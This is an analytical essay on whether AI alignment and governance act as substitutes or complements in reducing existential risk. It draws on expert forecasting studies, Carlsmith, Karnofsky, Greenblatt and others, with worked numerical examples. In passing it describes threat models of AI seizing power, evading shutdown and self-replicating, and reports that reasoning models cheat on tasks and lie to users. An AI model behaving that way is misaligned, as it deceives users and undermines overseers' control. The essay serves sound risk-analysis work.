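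The concerned participants thought that a sufficiently advanced AI would probably acquire goals that made killing humans useful, or at least an acceptable side effect. The skeptics agreed that such goals were possible but saw no strong reason to expect them. Some argued that systems trained on human data would learn human values, which would make adequate alignment more likely. Others argued that an AI outside human control might be indifferent to people and spend its time on mathematics. The second argument lowers the risk if alignment is inadequate, but doesn't make inadequate alignment less likely.

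One skeptic's forecast seems to have been low mainly for reasons other than the AI's goals. Gus (an alias given by the study) put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, but the overall chance of existential catastrophe at only 0.5%. For both estimates to hold, everything else this route to catastrophe requires, including that the AI arrives before 2100 and succeeds, can have a combined chance of no more than about 3%.

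The difficulty of killing everyone is another barrier outside the table, and one of the study's questions gives a rough idea of how much it matters. Participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned camp and 1% among the skeptics, a ratio of about 32, compared with about 170 for existential catastrophe. The difficulty of killing the survivors might therefore explain a factor of about five, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

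**Society's response** comes closest to the likelihood that governance is adequate. The skeptics expected people to notice dangerous AI and act against it. One skeptic, Blake, argued that humanity's ability and determination to control AI mattered at least as much as the AI's capabilities or goals.

Yet the skeptics did not consistently expect more regulation. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing before AI systems were deployed, compared with 10% for the median skeptic. In a quick forecast of whether the US would adopt at least four of 12 proposed AI policies, the concerned group said 65% and the skeptics 15%. In a longer exercise that required five of the 12, the concerned group said 36% and the skeptics 50%. The order reversed after a small change in the question and more time to think, so these figures are weak evidence of the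 camps' views on governance. The skeptics may also have expected AI to give governments little reason to act by 2030.

### Forecasts on alignment, policy and other barriers

The next table gives each camp's median answers to nine of the questions. "Yes" is the risk of existential catastrophe if the event happens by 2030, and "no" is the risk if it does not.

| Event | Concerned: chance | Yes | No | Skeptics: chance | Yes | No |
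|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Testers find AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI | 30% | 30% | 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| US adopts at least five of 12 AI policies | 36% | 18% | 27.8% | 50% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| US requires testing before deployment | 80% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
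| Enforced international pause of six months or more | 5% | 9% | 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 17% | 22.2% | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% | 25.8% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.11% |

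Each figure is a separate median, so a row may not match any one person's forecasts. Some rows cannot match anyone's, because both conditional forecasts are on the same side of the group's overall median. The participants also seem to have treated most events as evidence about the wider world, so the table does not show how much they thought each event would itself change the risk.

The concerned group responds most to good news about alignment. A theoretical solution would cut their median to 2%, and a pause would cut it to 9%. Neither would change the skeptics' forecasts much. The skeptics respond more to whether the technology to kill everyone is likely to exist, which doesn't change the concerned group's median.

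### Chains of success and chains of failure

Teshi, a concerned participant, thought the camps built their forecasts in opposite ways. A skeptic using what Teshi called "default-success" reasoning lists the things that must all happen for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities. A concerned person using "default-failure" reasoning does the same for the things that must all happen for humanity to survive. Either method can give a low number, but the skeptic's number is the chance of extinction and the concerned person's is the chance of survival.

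These two methods lead to opposite combination rules. Suppose alignment guards against one possible failure and governance guards against another. The two failures are independent, and each has a 60% chance of happening without its protection and a 10% chance with it.

| | Catastrophe needs both failures | Catastrophe needs only one |
|---|---|---|
| Neither protection | 36% | 84% |
| One protection | 6% | 64% |
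| Both protections | 1% | 19% |
| **I, in points** | **+25** | **−25** |

If catastrophe requires both failures, the risk with neither protection is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If one failure is enough, the chance that neither happens is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so the risk is 84%. The protections are therefore substitutes in default-success reasoning and complements in default-failure reasoning.

Other participants described the camps in similar terms. Flint, a skeptic, wrote that extinction would require a series of outcomes and would be very unlikely if any one of them failed to occur. Yael, from the concerned group, summarized the skeptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and the concerned case as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". When the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary of the study, a reader pointed out that the skeptics had omitted this last idea when describing the concerned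 group's arguments.

This suggests that skeptics think either alignment or governance is enough, while concerned people think both are needed. But the participants' chains also contained many other steps. Hank, another skeptic, listed the creation of superintelligence as one step and the superintelligence being misaligned or malevolent as another. A chain can be long because of barriers that neither alignment nor governance affects, so the conditional forecasts are a better test of this difference.

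### Do the skeptics think either factor is enough?

The median skeptic's forecast stayed at 0.10% after news of a solution to alignment. It should have fallen to almost nothing if they thought alignment alone was enough. The forecast also varied little across the policy questions, where the largest difference was between 0.10% with five new policies and 0.14% without them.

The lack of movement has other possible explanations. A panel chosen by the concerned team would have decided whether a theoretical solution existed, and the skeptics put little trust in that team's experts. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered a related question said they would not change their forecasts even if prominent alignment researchers halved theirs. A skeptic might also expect engineers to make AI safe by trial and error, with or without a theory.

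Some of their written comments sound like the either-is-enough rule. James argued that AI experts underestimated how extensive guardrails would be and how much good imperfect ones would do. But this is mainly a claim that decent protection is likely and doesn't have to be flawless. James did not say what would happen if the guardrails failed and alignment held, or the reverse.

### Do the concerned participants think both are needed?

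Stella, a concerned participant, came close to saying that one well-aligned AI is not enough unless something also controls the others. She expected someone eventually to build a highly intelligent system with a dangerous goal, and argued that building a safe system first would help only if it could stop the unsafe one. Other concerned participants argued that commercial and political pressure would push companies ahead even if alignment remained unsolved, but that argument concerns how likely the failures are rather than how they combine.

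The numbers fit the both-needed rule badly. Under that rule, the risk is equally high unless both alignment and governance are adequate. Someone whose overall forecast is 25% must therefore put that high risk at 25% or more. If learning that alignment had been solved would lower their forecast to 2%, they must think that a solution would leave at least a 92% chance that both are adequate, because an 8% chance of facing a 25% risk already adds 2 points. This assumes that the news changes only how likely the situations are, not how dangerous they are. Few of the concerned participants seem to have had that much faith in governance, and Yael described both alignment and coordination as looking hard.

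The 25% and the 2% are medians that may come from different people, but one participant's answers suggest the same conclusion. Ume put the overall risk at 60%, but would have lowered it to 3% if testers had found that AI could replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Ume reasoned that a system willing to reveal such abilities would probably be aligned. If Ume thought safety required both alignment and adequate governance, that finding would also have to imply at least a 95% chance that governance was adequate. A much simpler explanation is that Ume thought alignment alone would remove most of the danger.

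Even for Stella, widespread success at controlling AI would remove most of the risk. She put the risk at 1% if AI under human control made the world economy grow by 15% in a year, and at about 20% otherwise. She thought methods good enough to control such systems would probably work on later ones, or that the early systems would help invent new methods.

Better governance also reassured some concerned participants. Six of the 11 lowered their forecasts during the debate, and three of those mentioned growing attention from the public and policymakers or the prospect of regulation. One of the three dropped from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or pause now seemed more likely. This participant may have thought a slowdown would reduce the risk by itself, or that it would leave more time to solve alignment. The second view would make governance valuable even to someone who thought only alignment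 mattered in the end.

### Do the skeptics rely on another barrier?

The skeptics' answers fit this explanation best. Their median risk was 0.75% if superforecasters came to expect technology capable of causing extinction and 0.19% if they did not. It was 0.05% if AI investment collapsed and 0.11% if it did not, presumably because a collapse would make dangerous AI less likely to arrive by 2100. These questions concern the two barriers outside the table, the means to kill everyone and the pace of AI progress.

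Kim, a skeptic, thought that if testers found that AI could replicate and avoid shutdown, a single mistake or one ill-intentioned person could release a dangerous AI, even if most AI systems were aligned. Kim still expected humanity to survive, reasoning that extinction is hard to cause and that other AI systems would help defend people. Someone with this view could think both protections are needed to prevent a disaster and still give a low forecast of extinction in all four cells.

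Alignment and governance still matter to some skeptics despite the extra barrier. The same finding would have raised Kim's forecast from 0.02% to 5% and Gus's from 0.5% to 5%. Kim gave it only a 0.1% chance of happening by 2030, and Gus gave it 3.5%. Their low forecasts depended partly on dangerous AI being unlikely to appear soon. Even so, the finding would have moved them only part of the way to the concerned group's median, which is well above 5%.

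The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data package lists each participant's conditional forecasts, so researchers could repeat the calculation for the both-needed rule with each concerned participant's numbers. They could also check whether the people most reassured by an alignment solution would also be the most reassured by a pause. If so, the both-needed rule would be even harder to defend, because each of those people would have to expect that if either factor turned out well, the other would too.

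## Which published arguments need one factor, and which need both?

People who write at length about AI risk usually describe how a catastrophe would happen and what could prevent it. That is often enough to fill in some cells of the two-by-two table, even though none of the writers below had it in mind. A single argument also avoids a problem with the survey data, where medians from different people may be inconsistent with each other.

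### Survival stories: any one layer is enough

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways that humanity could survive advanced AI:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
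- Oversight: some powerful systems do have that goal, but people reliably detect and disable them.

This is the Swiss cheese model, a standard model of accident prevention in which every layer of protection has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Here, humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. The time frame is a few thousand years, and destruction includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy.

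The philosophers estimate the risk by multiplying the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on through all four. They compare this to a series of coin tosses in which humanity survives if any coin lands heads and tosses the next one only after a tail. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

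The next table gives their five invented forecasters. The percentages for the four layers are chances of success.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction | r00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 54% |
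| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 86% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

The last column, added for this report, counts the ban as governance and gives the risk if both the ban and alignment fail. It assumes that a technical plateau would not affect the odds of either. The risk is zero if at least one succeeds, so the interaction index equals r00 for every forecaster. All five follow the either-is-enough rule, although the pessimist thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely as the strong optimist does. Their estimates of the chance of survival, 34% and 99.99%, differ only by a factor of about three, though Cappelen and colleagues describe this as a 6,561-fold disagreement about survival.

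The zeros follow from the definitions of success. A ban succeeds only if it prevents dangerous systems for thousands of years, and alignment succeeds only if it stops AI from destroying humanity. Adequate alignment in the two-by-two table is a weaker condition that leaves misuse possible. If misuse left the moderate optimist with a 5% risk under alignment alone, the index would fall from +25 to +20.

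### What if the layers fail together?

Cappelen and colleagues write that survival depends partly on whether the holes in the layers are independent. Their multiplication does not assume independence, because each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. But people may enter the wrong numbers. Someone asked about oversight might give its chance of working in general, instead of its chance of working after efforts to ban dangerous AI and to align it have both failed.

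Suppose the world has an even chance of being careful or reckless about AI. A ban, alignment and oversight each have an 80% chance of working in a careful world and a 20% chance in a reckless one, so each has a 50% chance overall. A technical plateau has a 50% chance in either world. The chance that all four fail is 13%, about twice the 6.25% you would get by multiplying four 50% chances of failure. If the ban fails, the world is probably reckless, so alignment's chance of success drops from 50% to 32%. If alignment fails too, oversight's chance drops to 24%.

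The shared cause also raises r00 from 25% to 38%, but the other three cells stay at zero. Correlated failures can therefore make catastrophe much more likely without changing the combination rule. The effect grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if the failures are independent, and 10% if the techniques always fail together.

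There are good reasons to expect some correlation. Cappelen and colleagues first call the obstacles to each story structurally independent, but later acknowledge that conflict between humans and AI systems would make both alignment and oversight harder. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past industrial disasters to AI, criticizes the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random, when risk in real disasters depends on how the whole system is organized.

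One layer's success can also weaken another. The philosophers imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They therefore suggest that some safety work should aim to turn accidents into support for a ban. In their scenario, good safety technology makes a ban less likely, which changes how likely each of the four situations is but not how dangerous each would be.

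### Carlsmith's chain of premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith divides one route to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that plans strategically and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
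| 3. Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises and gets 5.1%. He stresses that this estimate is unstable, since low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

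Premise 3 covers the difficulty of alignment, and premises 4 and 5 cover society's failure to correct the problem. Premise 4 could be false if people respond to earlier, smaller incidents, or if regulation and market pressure make companies careful. Premise 5 could be false if the world acts after $1 trillion in damage.

On this reading, either protection is enough, because the product is zero if alignment is easy enough to make premise 3 false or if companies and governments always correct the problem in time. When both protections fail completely, premises 3, 4 and 5 are all true, and r00 is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 49%.

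Protections are more likely to reduce these probabilities than to eliminate them. If better alignment research halves the probability of premise 3 and better governance halves that of premise 5, either one alone cuts the risk from 5.1% to 2.6%, and both together cut it to 1.3%. The index is then +1.3 points and the ratio index R is 1, which is the pattern of independent proportional cuts. This result depends on each protection acting on a different premise and leaving the other probabilities unchanged.

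Carlsmith's premises do not fully separate the two factors. Premise 3 depends partly on the temptation to deploy an unaligned system, which he expects regulation and legal liability to reduce. Governance could therefore make premise 3 false without any progress on alignment. The probability for premise 5 also assumes that alignment is hard. If research made failures rarer, people might catch a larger share of them. For example, if governance stopped half of all failures when they were common and three-quarters when they were rare, R would be 0.5, which indicates complements, but the index would still be slightly positive.

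Both this argument and the survival stories multiply the chances of several failures, all of which must happen for humanity to lose. Using this method does not make a writer a skeptic, although Teshi associated it with skeptics in the 2023 debate. Carlsmith calls his estimate disturbingly high, and Cappelen and colleagues use theirs to argue for a risk of at least 5%.

### Does a halt replace alignment or buy time for it?

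Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put governance first. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. It would ban using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train an AI model, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict some research, because better algorithms make models stronger without extra computation.

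The halt has to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

While the halt holds, it substitutes for alignment, because there is no superintelligence to lose control of. The risk with governance alone (r01) is therefore low, while the risk with neither is very high. With alignment alone, the researchers list misuse, war and extreme concentrations of power among the remaining dangers, but think humanity could probably survive them. For extinction, these answers resemble the either-is-enough rule. The researchers put governance first because they think alignment is very unlikely to be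 ready in time without it.

They also intend the halt to be temporary. It would last until researchers solved the critical problems in alignment, which might take decades. Whether the halt substitutes for alignment therefore depends on how long it can last and how far ahead the forecaster is looking.

Suppose a halt has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, alignment remains unsolved, and a collapse brings a 50% risk of catastrophe. Suppose the risk is also 50% with neither a halt nor alignment, 5% with alignment alone, and 2% with both.

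| Years covered by the forecast | Chance that the halt has collapsed | Governance only (r01) | I, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 9% | +38 |
| 30 | 45% | 23% | +24 |
| 70 | 76% | 38% | +9 |

The halt is a good substitute for alignment over 10 years but a poor one over 70. If the forecast period were long enough to make a collapse certain, r01 would equal r00 and the index would be −3, making the halt and alignment slight complements. An interviewer would also have to say whether a halt that collapses after 30 years counts as adequate governance. Cappelen and colleagues give some reason to expect an eventual collapse. They cite bans and abandoned technologies that followed disasters such as the Hindenburg fire, but note that none has shaped technology for a thousand years.

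The halt might also have no natural end. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Großmann criticizes the institute for treating alignment as a problem with a permanent solution. He argues that people's values differ and change over time, that no general procedure can certify a complex system for every situation it might encounter, and that AI may alter the values it is supposed to follow. If he is right, governments would have to keep the halt forever or lift it while some risk remained. But his mathematical evidence concerns worst cases, and he accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. A government could reasonably lift a halt based on strong evidence of safety, even without a general proof.

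### Does everyone have to adopt alignment?

Carlsmith also gives the best statement of the argument that an alignment method protects nobody unless every leading developer uses it. Over time, more companies and governments will be able to build powerful AI, and some will be more cautious than others. Even if most are responsible, a few may overestimate how safe their systems are, or care more about profit and power than about harm to others. Developers who spend less on alignment may also improve their systems faster. The others must then either cut corners to keep up or let the least careful developers have the most powerful AI.

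The argument is strongest when safety requires large sacrifices from developers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* lists unwillingness to accept a "safety tax", such as weaker performance, among the failures that many alignment techniques may share. Having several techniques does not help if a developer is unwilling to accept the drawbacks of any of them.

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of adopting a reliable alignment method. The chance that at least one doesn't adopt it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a single developer without the method creates a 40% risk of catastrophe, inventing the method without enforcing its use leaves a risk of about 16%.

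| What governance can do | Neither | Method only | Governance only | Both | I, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make developers adopt a method | 40% | 16% | 40% | 0% | −16 |
| Also stop unaligned systems | 40% | 16% | 2% | 0% | +22 |

In the top row, governance is useless until researchers have an alignment method for it to enforce, so the two are complements. With 100 developers instead of ten, at least one would almost certainly refuse to use the method, and the index would be close to −40, the value it takes when both factors are strictly needed. In the bottom row, governance can also stop dangerous systems, so the two are substitutes.

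The table also uses a weak definition of alignment, which requires only that a method exists. By the usual standard, alignment is inadequate if one leading developer ignores the method, so the adoption argument shows only that good governance makes adequate alignment more likely.

In reply to his own argument, Carlsmith suggests that developers' systems may all be safe or unsafe together, even without coordination, because they face the same technical problem. If alignment is easy, careless developers may achieve it too. He also notes that drug companies compete fiercely without a general race to abandon safety. But he attributes this partly to regulation and liability, so the example also supports the case for governance.

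*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) offers a reply from economics, showing that a user can sometimes get the full benefit of a perfectly aligned model by consulting several misaligned ones. In its example, drug companies supply AI models that advise a doctor, and each model favors its own company's products. The biases cancel out if all the relevant companies take part. This works for advice because the doctor can compare answers and decide, but it offers little protection against a system that escapes from one careless company and acts on its own.

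Großmann writes that alignment should "complement, rather than substitute for" political and institutional measures, using "complement" in its everyday sense to mean that alignment does not replace governance. He argues that individually aligned systems can still cause serious harm together, through competition and feedback between AI, people and institutions. This means that r10 is above zero, but it does not establish the both-needed rule, because it does not show how much governance would help if alignment failed. If alignment prevented only the harm from misaligned systems and governance prevented only the collective harm, the result would match the pattern for two separate sources, with an index only slightly below zero.

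### Karnofsky's case for luck

In *Success without dignity* (2023), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that humanity might avoid an AI takeover even if the communities working on existential risk from misaligned AI don't grow, gain influence, or make any surprising discoveries. He put the chance of avoiding takeover in that case at more than 10%.

His optimism begins with the possibility that aligning AI systems of roughly human ability is easy, or not a problem at all. Simple measures, such as training some AI systems to look for faults in others, could be enough. If alignment also took few resources, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones. They might then help researchers find alignment methods for stronger AI, persuade policymakers to monitor dangerous projects, or make computer networks much harder to attack. In this story, success at alignment makes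 good governance more likely, which reverses the causal order in the adoption argument.

We can't infer the risk when both protections are inadequate from the 10%. That estimate is for futures with minimal effort, and part of Karnofsky's point is that alignment could turn out to be adequate even then. Suppose it does in 15% of minimal-effort futures, and 80% of those avoid takeover. The chance of success is then 12% even if takeover is certain in every other future, so a person could agree with his estimate and still put r00 at 100%.

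His reasons for doubt suggest why the figure is low. He considers three objections, each of which he thinks is less than 50% likely: AI might surpass human abilities too quickly, human-level ability might come with dangerous ambitions, and a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones. If the three were independent and any one was enough for takeover, the chance that none held would be more than 0.5³, or 12.5%. He does not make this calculation, but it is consistent with his estimate of more than 10%.

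Karnofsky thinks humanity could fail even if efforts to reduce the risk go very well, or succeed even if they go badly, but that every improvement in alignment research, monitoring or security helps. This implies that r11 is above zero and that risk falls as either protection improves, so he does not hold the flat rule, in which neither factor matters much. His view leaves open whether improving one protection reduces risk more when the other is already good.

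Some of the evidence has changed since 2023. Karnofsky was encouraged that the best models of the time had received very little reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a system for its results. He expected developers to use more of it, and they now rely on it heavily. Scher and colleagues point out that reasoning models cheat on their tasks and lie to users, despite developers' efforts to stop them.

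Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar behavior. In his 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he argues that current models usually fail in ways related to their assigned task rather than by secretly pursuing unrelated goals. If so, people can use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, much as Karnofsky hoped. But Barak says more capable systems could still begin to scheme, and even the present kind of misalignment could do great harm when AI systems do important jobs.

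### Takeover by AI and takeover by people

The combination rule also depends on which outcome someone is forecasting. Carlsmith counts only catastrophes in which misaligned AI seeks power, and explicitly excludes those in which AI gives power to the wrong people. Karnofsky also estimates only the risk of AI takeover. Aligned AI prevents such a takeover almost by definition, but it could still help a small group seize control of a country or the world.

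Barak argues that a model's good character is a poor defense against such a group. An AI system in a secure government facility may know too little about the outside world to recognize that it is helping with a coup, and military users will demand systems that follow predictable rules and rarely refuse orders. He also does not want AI systems to leak secrets on their own judgment, even for a good cause. He would rather give courts, legislators, journalists and citizens powerful AI to help them watch those in power.

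In the invented example below, misaligned AI is a less useful tool for a coup because it does not reliably obey the plotters.

| Outcome | Neither | Alignment only | Governance only | Both | I, in points | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI seizes power | 40% | 3% | 4% | 1% | +34 | 3.3 |
| A few people seize power with AI | 10% | 30% | 2% | 2% | −20 | 0.33 |
| Either of these | 50% | 33% | 6% | 3% | +14 | 0.76 |

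For AI takeover, alignment and governance are substitutes, whether measured in points or ratios. For a seizure of power by people, they are complements on both measures. For the risk of either event, they are substitutes in points and complements in ratios. The example assumes that only one of the two events can happen, so the risks in the last row are the sums of those above, and the index in points adds up in the same way.

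The value of governance changes even more. If alignment is already adequate, governance cuts the risk of AI takeover by only 2 percentage points, but it cuts the risk of either AI takeover or human tyranny by 30. So after alignment is solved, a funder who worried about both outcomes would see much more reason to improve governance than one who worried only about AI takeover.

This assumes that governance limits the powerful as well as their AI. Barak warns that restricting advanced AI to governments and trusted companies might reduce misuse but make it easier to concentrate power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their halt would create some authoritarian risk, though less, in their view, than the present course. Suppose strict controls raised the risk of a human seizure of power from 30% to 35% when AI is aligned. Governance would then raise the combined risk from 33% to 36% when AI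 is aligned, but cut it from 50% to 6% when AI is misaligned. Because the effect of governance would change direction (a crossover), the two factors would be substitutes on every scale.

Leaders in AI safety seem increasingly concerned about people seizing power. At a February 2026 meeting for leading figures in the field, 59 attendees answered a survey and let the organizers publish their answers. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at 25%. Forty-three of the 59 wanted the field to devote more resources to preventing people from using AI to seize power, while respondents on average leaned slightly toward devoting fewer to misaligned AI. When asked which kinds of work most needed more resources, they favored advocacy and policy over technical safety research.

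These answers do not show that the leaders think both factors are needed. Respondents said where extra effort should go, so one could favor governance simply because fewer people were working on it. Organizers had chosen whom to invite, and popular papers that circulated at the meeting urged more attention to takeovers by humans. Respondents also interpreted the outcome differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

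The time frame matters as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, skeptics and concerned participants were far apart on existential catastrophe by 2100, but their median forecasts for a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years were 30% and 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlighted the finding that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that scale.

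A skeptic's very low forecast for extinction by 2100 usually keeps r00, and therefore the interaction index, very small. A 30% forecast for severe harm over a thousand years sets no useful limit, so the skeptic's index could be as large as any concerned participant's. A table that looks flat for the first outcome may therefore show a clear combination rule for the second. Because the two questions differ in both outcome and time frame, the medians cannot show how much of the increase came from either one.

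## Does risk fall gradually or at a threshold as governance improves?

The two-by-two table cannot show how risk changes between inadequate and adequate governance. A few researchers, however, have estimated the risk at several levels of effort or argued about how much international coordination would be enough. A simple model of how a threshold might arise makes their answers easier to interpret.

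### Need and supply

Suppose that aligning advanced AI takes a certain number of years of safety research. Governance supplies those years by holding back the most powerful systems while researchers work, and catastrophe follows if the supply falls short of the need. The risk at any level of governance is then the probability that the need exceeds the supply:

risk(s) = P(need > s), where s is the number of years supplied.

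The three invented forecasters below all give three years as their median estimate of the time needed. The first is certain of it. The second thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the true figure is within a factor of two of that (1.5 to 6 years), and the third gives the same odds that it is within a factor of ten (about four months to 30 years). The last two columns assume a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

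| Time supplied | Certain | Within a factor of two | Within a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| 1 year | 100% | 94% | 68% |
| 2 years | 100% | 72% | 57% |
| 4 years | 0% | 34% | 45% |
| 10 years | 0% | 4% | 30% |
| 30 years | 0% | 0% | 16% |

All three forecasters believe in a threshold, but only one is certain where it is, and that forecaster's risk estimate drops in one step. The other two estimates fall gradually only because those forecasters don't know where the threshold is, and the least certain forecaster's estimate falls most gently. A gradual decline in someone's answers therefore doesn't show that they think each extra year makes the world a little safer. An interviewer could check by asking the forecaster to suppose that exactly three years are needed. If their estimates then drop in one step, the forecaster believes in a threshold.

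Real forecasters have good reason to be uncertain about the need, because nobody knows how difficult alignment is. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses a graph by the researcher Chris Olah to show several possible levels of difficulty. In an easy case, developers only have to train away bad behavior that is easy to detect.

### Easy, intermediate and hopeless alignment

The model also implies that the value of governance depends on how hard alignment is. In the next example, poor governance provides six months and good governance provides ten years. In each row, the forecaster is uncertain by a factor of three about how much time is needed.

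| Median need | Risk with poor governance | Risk with good governance | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (easy) | 5% | 0% | 5 |
| 3 years (intermediate) | 95% | 14% | 81 |
| 100 years (nearly hopeless) | 100% | 98% | 2 |

Governance matters most when alignment is moderately difficult. It makes little difference if alignment is easy, because six months is usually plenty of time to solve it, or if alignment is nearly hopeless, because even ten years is far too short.

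The same two factors can therefore be complements or substitutes, depending on how much alignment improves. Suppose a research breakthrough turns a nearly hopeless problem into an intermediate one. The benefit of governance rises from 2 points to 81, so the interaction index I is −79 and the two are complements. If a second breakthrough makes the problem easy, the benefit falls from 81 points to 5. The index for that step is +76, which makes them substitutes. (In ratios, both steps indicate complements, because good governance removes nearly all of the 5% risk that remains when alignment is easy.)

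A funder deciding whether to keep supporting governance after progress on alignment therefore needs to know where that progress started. Someone who thinks alignment is close to hopeless should expect early progress to make governance more valuable, while someone who thinks it is moderately hard should expect early progress to make governance less valuable.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has estimated the risk of AI takeover at five levels of political will. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes each level mainly by the lead time it provides, meaning how long developers can spend on safety before they have to move on.

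| Plan | Level of effort |
|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled transition to powerful AI |
| B | The US government secures one to three years |
| C | A leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety |
| D | A small team inside a company works with little support and limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort |

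The estimated risk is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. In the threshold model, this means that alignment needs almost no deliberate effort in 25% of futures, fails even after ten years of cooperation in 7%, and depends on the amount of effort in the other 68%.

Those 68 points are spread over the four steps from Plan E to Plan A, so at least one step must lower the risk by 17 points or more. Many different curves fit the figures for Plans E and A. Most of the fall will have happened by Plan C if most of the 68% of futures need only a few months of work, but will come between Plans B and A if they need several years.

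Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work toward Plans C and D. Readers can't infer from this advice where risk drops most, because the value of working toward a plan also depends on how likely that work is to succeed. For example, making a 10-point drop in risk five percentage points more likely lowers overall risk by half a point, as does making a 50-point drop one percentage point more likely.

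### Christiano's world without effort

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the overall chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%. He thought the chance would be about 50% in a world that made no effort to avoid takeover. If that lack of effort continued indefinitely, he put the chance of eventual takeover at perhaps 80–90%, assuming nothing else went wrong.

The 50% figure allows for a good chance that alignment is easy. Christiano thought companies might solve the problem just by trying to make a good product, or because their staff and leaders were modestly concerned about it. He also said he had very little idea how serious the problem would be. A forecaster that uncertain about how much governance is needed will estimate that risk falls gradually as governance improves, even if it actually falls sharply at a threshold.

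The rise from 50% to 80–90% is consistent with the effort needed growing over time. Ordinary commercial care might be enough for early systems but fail with much more capable ones.

Christiano warned that "no effort" does not seem fully coherent as a condition, and that the answer depends heavily on what it means. For example, a company that fixes a deceptive model because customers complain has made some effort. He also found it hard to separate voluntary measures from government regulation, so his figures are difficult to assign to either alignment or governance. Like Karnofsky's estimate for minimal effort, his 50% is not the risk in the "neither" cell.

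Christiano discussed his estimates with a reader who put the risk at 95%, but they assumed different conditions. The reader assumed that whatever policies people tried would be insufficient for the actual danger. In the threshold model, the risk is then 100% by definition, because supply falls short of need. The reader's remaining 5% allowed for luck. Christiano assumed a low level of effort, which might still be sufficient. He thought the figures also reflected a real disagreement, because he was not persuaded by the arguments that takeover is the strong default.

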